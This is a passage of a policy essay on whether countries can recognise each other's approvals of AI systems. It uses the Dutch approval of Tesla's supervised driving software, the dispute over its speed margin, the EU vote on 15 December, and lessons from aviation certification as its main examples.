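|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes | An authority approves the type |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | An authority approves the type |
| China | No | Yes | Chinese authorities admit the product under national rules |
| United States | No | Yes | The manufacturer certifies the car itself |

China is outside the agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, so a Dutch approval has no automatic effect there, even if the car runs the same model weights in both countries. China's data rules are also a main reason companies build regional versions.

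UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. The rules that UN News reported in June 2026 cover fully automated driving. China, the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed them together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A UN official told Xinhua that all six had endorsed them (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

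Endorsement does not mean that the six will accept each other's approvals. The drafters prepared parallel versions for the two agreements, and only the 1958 version provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals. An AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date, which would fit the usual timetable for a regulation under the 1958 agreement.

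China's mandatory standard builds on the global text but adds more detailed technical rules and its own standardised test scenarios, according to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. A company could reuse the structure of its safety case there and still have to run different tests.

Even the 1958 Agreement works less well for learned driving models than for headlamps. A headlamp shines equally far in every country, but Regulation 157 requires a car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. An authority in one country may know little about another country's rules or how drivers there interpret them.

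### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved software version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's FSD Supervised, according to The Next Web (2026). The system did not fully comply with Regulation 171, so the approval also relied on Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on approving vehicles.

Article 39 lets an authority approve technology that the existing rules do not provide for. The manufacturer has to explain why the technology cannot meet the rules and provide test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety. Until the European Commission authorises the approval for the whole Union, it is provisional and applies only in the country that issued it, unless other member states choose to recognise it on their own territory. RDW points out that Ford used this article for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the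 wheel on motorways.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dashboard of its evidence, lists five exemptions that the company requested. It wanted the car to be able to:

- start manoeuvres on motorways by itself, without asking the driver to hold the wheel;
- do the same on other roads;
- start a manoeuvre even if the system had just warned the driver to pay attention;
- corner with more sideways force than the regulation allows;
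- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases, to suit the surrounding traffic.

Tesla argues that rules written for deterministic software do not fit a neural network that learns from human driving. Most developers of end-to-end driving models could make the same argument, so how the EU handles this case may affect many later ones.

### American miles and European tests

Tesla's dashboard and RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* together describe a large body of evidence, most of it from North America.

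| Evidence | Where | Amount | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' driving in 2025 | North America | About 1.9 billion miles | 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features |
| Tesla engineers' driving | Eight European countries | Over 793,000 miles | No collisions due to the system's performance |
| Tesla's fixed routes | Six European cities | Over 230,000 scenario tests | More than 99% passed, no safety-critical events |
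| RDW's own tests | Test tracks and public roads | Over 1,000 runs and 3,000 hours | The system met the requirements |

In 2025 Tesla recorded about 2,500 miles with FSD Supervised in North America for each mile in Europe. The American miles are weak evidence for the European approval because RDW states that vehicles in the two regions use different software versions, and that the American version is "NOT comparable" to the European one. RDW does not say whether the neural networks have different weights or whether only the functions around them differ, so the size of any retraining effect is unknown.

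Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, time of day, congestion or the difficulty of the traffic situation. Drivers may switch the system on when the road is easy. The supervising driver prevents some collisions, so the figures measure the driver and the system together.

In one of its comparisons, Tesla finds that FSD in North America has fewer collisions than manual driving in Europe, although European roads are safer. That is a good sign for the American version, but it compares R_A(f_A) with human drivers in B, and the regulator needs to know how the European version drives in Europe.

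The European driving is direct evidence on that question, but there is too little of it to show much about collisions. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about two major or minor collisions per million miles in North America. At that rate, they would average one or two over 793,000 miles, so it is not surprising that the European driving had none. With 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 3.8 per million miles. Trained engineers also supervised the car, whereas most customers have no such training.

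The fixed routes are better suited to finding common faults. The car passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

RDW relied on a more relevant comparison, between European test cars running FSD Supervised and recent Teslas without it, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) of European driving with the system. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics, and the assessment took more than 18 months. When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In its June explanation, it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe".

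By then almost 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the approved system installed, "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. If the system had been active throughout, Tesla's North American figures would imply about three major collisions over that distance. The Dutch result could mean that the European version or Dutch roads are safer, that drivers used the system for only part of the distance, or that RDW did not count every crash as "relevant", a term it does not define.

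### National recognition and the vote on 15 December

Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to recognise the Dutch approval of Tesla FSD, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that twelve EU countries had done so by 2 December, most recently Italy. Most of them are small, and approval for the whole Union needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, so a group of small countries cannot secure it alone.

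The main dispute was about speed. Tesla defended exceeding the limit with 708 randomly chosen samples of European driving above the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration judged the car's speed by the legal limit instead. In a letter of 30 April, it opposed approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026).

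France also objected to the speeding and to the monitoring of drivers, and announced its own tests in September. Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), but Germany had not recognised the Dutch approval on its own territory by early December.

Tesla then reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit, from 50 to 10 per cent, and RDW approved this and the other changes by 3 November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometres an hour. The product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

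The Commission moved the committee's meeting to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). On 4 December, France's transport minister announced that the country would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Topalidou's *France to back EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system* (2026) reports that the decision followed French road tests. France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback.

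A vote that day is possible but not certain. Jakobi reports that the Commission is preparing a draft decision but that, according to a Commission letter, all parties still consider technical changes necessary. If the Commission authorises the system, the approval will apply in all 27 countries. If it refuses, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions based on it will lapse after six months. If the vote falls short of the required majority, the Commission can still amend its draft or take it to an appeal committee.

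### Objections to the evidence

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, wants member states to vote no. In a letter to ministers on 12 June, ETSC (2026) asked whether anyone independent of Tesla had shown that the system improves safety without adding new risks. It also asked how RDW had assessed the danger that drivers would rely on the car too much after months of ordinary use. Track tests cannot measure that danger, and the engineers who drove Tesla's European test cars do not represent tired commuters well.

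ETSC also pointed to two American federal investigations, one into cars running red lights and the other into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras are degraded. If the American version is not comparable to the European one, neither its mileage nor its faults are proof about the European version. But the faults are good reasons for specific European tests, and ETSC asked whether RDW had examined those faults.

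According to ETSC, a Reuters investigation published on 28 May concluded that flawed methods inflate Tesla's American safety statistics. Reuters interviewed 11 independent traffic-safety researchers, among others. A second Reuters report found that Tesla had presented such statistics to the Swedish and Dutch regulators (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, The Star, 2026).

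RDW replied in its June explanation that it does not rely solely on the manufacturer's information. Its European comparison avoids the worst problems of the American figures, but RDW keeps commercially sensitive parts of the file confidential, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed each kind of evidence. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* reports that the organisation has asked RDW for the detailed evidence behind its safety statement. Other member states have to vote on the result of RDW's assessment, which the public has seen only in outline.

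Speed is easier for outsiders to measure. *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road in Brussels's 30-kilometre-an-hour zones. How serious this is depends on the version and its settings. The new margin allows up to 33 kilometres an hour in such a zone, while the old one allowed 45.

### Article 39 of the AI Act

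Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows the EU to authorise a testing body in another country to carry out assessments under the Act. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the requirements for European testing bodies or equivalent ones. The body would still assess systems against EU rules, so Article 39 does not provide for recognition of foreign rules or approvals.

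The EU has not announced any agreement on recognising test results that covers the AI Act. It has older agreements on product testing with Japan, Canada, Australia, the United States and others, but these apply only to listed sectors such as telecommunications equipment. It has no such agreement with China. The agreements need updating when the law changes. Swiss makers of medical devices lost their easy access to the EU market in May 2021 because new EU rules took effect before the EU and Switzerland had updated their agreement.

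Under such an agreement, an authorised laboratory in B could test the regional version against EU rules without sending any recordings abroad. But this would help only some companies, because the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and requires outside bodies mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot needs no certificate from such a body, so its developer would not benefit from an Article 39 agreement.

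### Duties under WTO rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade comes closer to a general duty to accept foreign results. Its members, including the EU, China, Japan and the United States, must accept the results of other members' conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own.

The importing country must be satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as its own in showing that a product meets the importing country's rules. It can ask for proof that the laboratory is competent, such as accreditation. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition and to give "positive consideration" to treating foreign technical rules as equivalent to their own.

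These duties make it hard for a country to reject all foreign tests without giving a reason. Rejecting a test of different weights is much easier to justify, because a laboratory, however good, cannot vouch for a model it never ran. A company that wants to rely on the agreement would need results for the regional version, from tests that reflect B's conditions.

The agreement covers goods, so it applies to cars and robots. An online chatbot is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's services agreement allows countries to recognise foreign certificates but does not require them to.

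### Aviation safety agreements

The United States and the EU have accepted much of each other's aircraft certification under an agreement in force since 2011. When Boeing designs an aircraft, the American aviation authority (FAA) certifies it, and its European counterpart (EASA) validates the certificate. EASA concentrates on new technology, unusual designs and points where European rules differ, rather than repeating every test, and it accepts many smaller changes without its own review. The two authorities exchange technical data, check each other's procedures and share information about faults in service.

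This works because an aircraft has a precisely documented design, and its manufacturer has to classify and record every change. The assessment can still fall behind the product, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. An early safety analysis gave the limit as 0.6 degrees for each movement. Boeing later raised it to 2.5 degrees, but some FAA engineers were still working from the old figure.

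The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 and EASA validated it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and EASA carried out its own review and test flights before letting it return to service. The US-EU aviation safety agreement remained in force, but EASA now examines more of the critical systems in American designs itself.

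An engineer who compared the two versions of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, could have seen that a limit had quadrupled. Comparing a driving model's weights before and after retraining doesn't reveal changes in this way. Jurisdictions that recognise each other's AI tests therefore need even stricter version control than aviation does, and a new test after changes that look small.

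### Conditions for recognising AI evaluations

An agreement on AI evaluations would first have to identify the approved version exactly, for example by a fingerprint of its weights. A product name is not enough, as Tesla's case shows. Countries that recognised the approval before November accepted a car that could exceed the speed limit by 50 per cent, while the committee will consider one that can exceed it by 10 per cent. Musk has also announced a version 15 with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, according to The Next Web. A favourable vote in December would provide little evidence about how that network drives, whatever the rules on software updates require.

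The countries would also need common tests, including a common definition of failure. Tesla and the Swedish authority looked at the same behaviour, but Tesla compared it with the traffic and the authority compared it with the speed limit. More driving data would not settle that disagreement. AI safety institutes have begun to compare methods for testing language models in joint exercises, but these do not oblige any country to accept another's verdict.

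An authority that accepts a foreign result must be able to examine the evidence behind it. Within the EU, confidentiality already limits what outsiders can learn from RDW's file. Between the EU and China, export rules could also block access to recordings of failures. An agreement could give B's assessors the right to inspect the evidence in A, or let both sides appoint an evaluator they both trust, as in the protocol described earlier.

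Finally, the countries would have to share reports of later incidents and agree on when one may suspend its recognition. If a regional version injures someone in B, A's authority needs to know, because the base model may have the same fault. RDW has increased Tesla's mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month. But ETSC notes that Europe has no independent body like the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate crashes involving such systems.

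A fingerprint can also show which countries' reports matter most, because a serious failure in one country is direct evidence about the model in every other country that uses identical weights.

### The case for national testing

A country can have good reasons to run its own tests even if it trusts the foreign laboratory. Even careful testing in Boston would not have revealed how badly the Boston model drove in Singapore, but a short local test would have. The Brussels speed measurements were also small, needing only 29 stretches of road.

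National objections also changed Tesla's product. RDW had approved the 50 per cent speed margin in April, and Tesla reduced it only after pressure from France, Germany and other countries. If the Dutch approval had applied across the EU from the first day, those countries would have had less power to get the change before the system reached their roads.

A manufacturer can choose which European authority to apply to, so the others have reason to worry that it will choose a lenient one. After Volkswagen's diesel scandal, the EU adopted the 2018 vehicle regulation, which gave the Commission and the member states more power to check cars that another country had approved. There is no evidence that Tesla chose the Netherlands for leniency, and the assessment took more than 18 months, which is not a sign of leniency. A second test by an authority the manufacturer did not choose is still a useful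 safeguard.

Separate national tests are much less useful for rare failures. If France ran 1,000 random scenarios without a failure, it could rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If all 27 member states did the same on their own roads and pooled the results, they could rule out an average rate above about 0.011 per cent. Pooling would require them to test the same weights and count failures the same way. A low average could still hide a higher rate in one country, which is a reason to publish each country's results as well as the total.

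National testing can also protect domestic manufacturers by delaying foreign ones. A country could make this harder by publishing its pass mark and its criteria for selecting scenarios before testing, and by applying them to local companies too. Data localization does not prevent either measure, because the country can run the tests at home and send only the results abroad.
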